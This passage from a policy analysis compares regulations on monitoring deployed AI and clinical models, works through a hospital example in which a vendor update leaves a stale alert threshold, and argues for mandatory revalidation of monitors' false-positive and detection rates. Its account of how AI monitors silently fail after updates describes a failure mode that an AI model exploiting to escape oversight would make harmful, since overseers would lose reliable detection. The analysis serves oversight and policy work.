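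One reason for the lack of detail may be that experts haven't agreed on the methods. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It imposes no duties, but it lists the setting of performance baselines and thresholds as a gap in current practice. Workshop participants wanted "deviation thresholds" that would prompt a review or a correction, but what should trigger a re-evaluation and how often to repeat it remained open questions.

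| Instrument | Status | Monitoring after release | Fresh check after a change | Recheck of the monitor's thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 (US banks) | Replaced in April 2026 | Expected | For material changes | Not mentioned |
| SR 26-2 (US banks) | Current, not enforceable | Sound practice | Changes influence the timing of validation | Not mentioned |
| Part 504 (New York banks) | In force | Required for transactions | Tests before and after implementation | Required |
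| SS1/23 (UK banks) | In effect | Expected | For material changes | Indirect, through validators' review of monitoring |
| FDA change control plans | Current, optional | Depends on the device and plan | Tests specified in the plan | Only if the plan includes it |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Duties start in 2027 and 2028 | Required | For substantial modifications | Not mentioned |
| EU Code of Practice | Current, voluntary | Expected | If the change undermines the safety explanation | Indirect, if safeguards weaken |
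| California SB 53 | In force | Incident reports | New report for substantially modified models | Not mentioned |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Current, voluntary | Required for certification | New risk assessment | Not mentioned |

### A hospital's vendor updates its model

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients on an average day, of whom 50 are about to deteriorate. A vendor's model gives each patient a risk score, and the hospital has set its own alert threshold. The model flags 5% of the stable patients and 70% of those about to deteriorate, so it produces about 48 false alerts and 35 correct ones a day.

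The vendor then releases a new version that improves AUROC from 0.94 to 0.95 but gives lower scores overall. The hospital keeps its old threshold. If scores follow bell curves, as in the earlier examples, the model now flags 1.6% of stable patients and 56% of those about to deteriorate. Nurses would probably be pleased to see 43 alerts a day instead of 83, with 65% of them correct instead of 42%, but the hospital now catches only 28 deteriorating patients a day instead of 35. If it had reset the threshold to flag 5% of stable patients again, it would have caught 37.

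In the United States, some software that supports clinical decisions falls outside the legal definition of a device. If the model is a device that the FDA cleared through its common 510(k) route, the first duty falls on the vendor. Under 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), the vendor must make a new submission if the update could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless an authorised plan under section 515C covers the change. With a plan, the vendor must run the tests in its modification protocol.

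Those tests would reveal the problem only if they measured detection at the hospital's threshold, which the vendor may not know. Section 515C also lets the FDA require that a plan include notification if the device does not function as intended, but here the software functions as the vendor intended.

21 CFR 803.30 requires the hospital to report a death or serious injury that a device may have caused or contributed to. To recognize such a case, staff would have to connect a patient's deterioration with an alert that never appeared. None of these clauses requires the hospital to count its alerts after the update.

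If the EU AI Act's high-risk duties apply to the model and the date is after 2 August 2028, Article 72 requires the vendor to analyse data on the model's performance in use, including data from hospitals where relevant. The vendor could notice the drop in detection, provided the data includes outcomes for patients who had no alert. A new conformity assessment under Article 43(4) is unlikely if the vendor had planned for the update.

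The hospital must also monitor the system on the basis of the vendor's instructions for use and, where relevant, inform the vendor, under Article 26(5). Article 13 requires those instructions to cover maintenance, including software updates. A hospital is in breach if the instructions require it to remeasure the alert rate after every new version and it doesn't. But a hospital could follow instructions that omit this step and miss the change.

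Stale thresholds are more likely to be caught under the EU regime, because it requires both the vendor and the deployer to keep monitoring the system. But much still depends on whether the vendor includes the relevant instruction in its manual.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor their products. Under its Annex III, the monitoring plan must contain indicators and threshold values for reassessing benefits and risks. Manufacturers must therefore choose their own thresholds, but the annex does not require them to recheck those thresholds after an update.

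### The case for prescribing revalidation

Supporters of a firm rule can argue that a duty to act should start with the update, because a company will seldom have evidence of a problem if a stale threshold has stopped the monitor from raising alerts. The company also has little commercial reason to look for one, since resetting a threshold may lengthen the review queue and delay a release, while the people harmed by a missed case are often outside the company. Rao and colleagues report that their workshop participants had similar worries about weak incentives.

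Critics usually object that technology moves faster than regulation. Rao and colleagues quote a warning by other researchers that today's standards are "unlikely to be sufficient in a year". Banks have made the same complaint about SR 11-7. Rob Nichols, head of the American Bankers Association, told the ABA Banking Journal (2026) that the old guidance predated generative AI, created uncertainty and held back innovation.

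*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, argues that the replacement guidance leaves banks to work out the risks of AI, especially agentic AI, for themselves.

The objection is strongest against rules that specify a method. Suppose a regulator had required companies to check a probe's AUROC after each update, which would have seemed sensible. That check missed nearly all the stale thresholds in Shire and Kim's tests, so companies would have passed it, changed nothing and documented their compliance. Fixed lists of triggers can also fail, as happened when the Toronto hospitals upgraded their troponin test.

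This objection is much weaker against a rule that specifies only what to measure and which event triggers the measurement. For example, a regulator could require a company to measure a monitor's false-positive and detection rates at its current threshold after any change to the monitored model, scorer, prompts or tools, and to keep the results. Such a rule doesn't specify a model, statistical test or target rate. New York's rule has a similar form and doesn't depend on the technology that banks used in 2017.

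A rule like this would still need a scheduled check to catch changes in traffic. A company could also technically comply by testing easy or outdated examples, so an inspector would have to review the examples as well as the rates. Some companies make small updates so often that the regulator would need to allow automatic checks, or a lighter procedure for changes that have repeatedly proved harmless.

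The FDA's plans are a compromise in which the manufacturer proposes tests that suit its product and the regulator can reject them if they are too weak. The tests can improve without a change in the law. For this to work, regulators need enough expertise to recognise, for instance, that a plan based only on AUROC would not detect a stale threshold.
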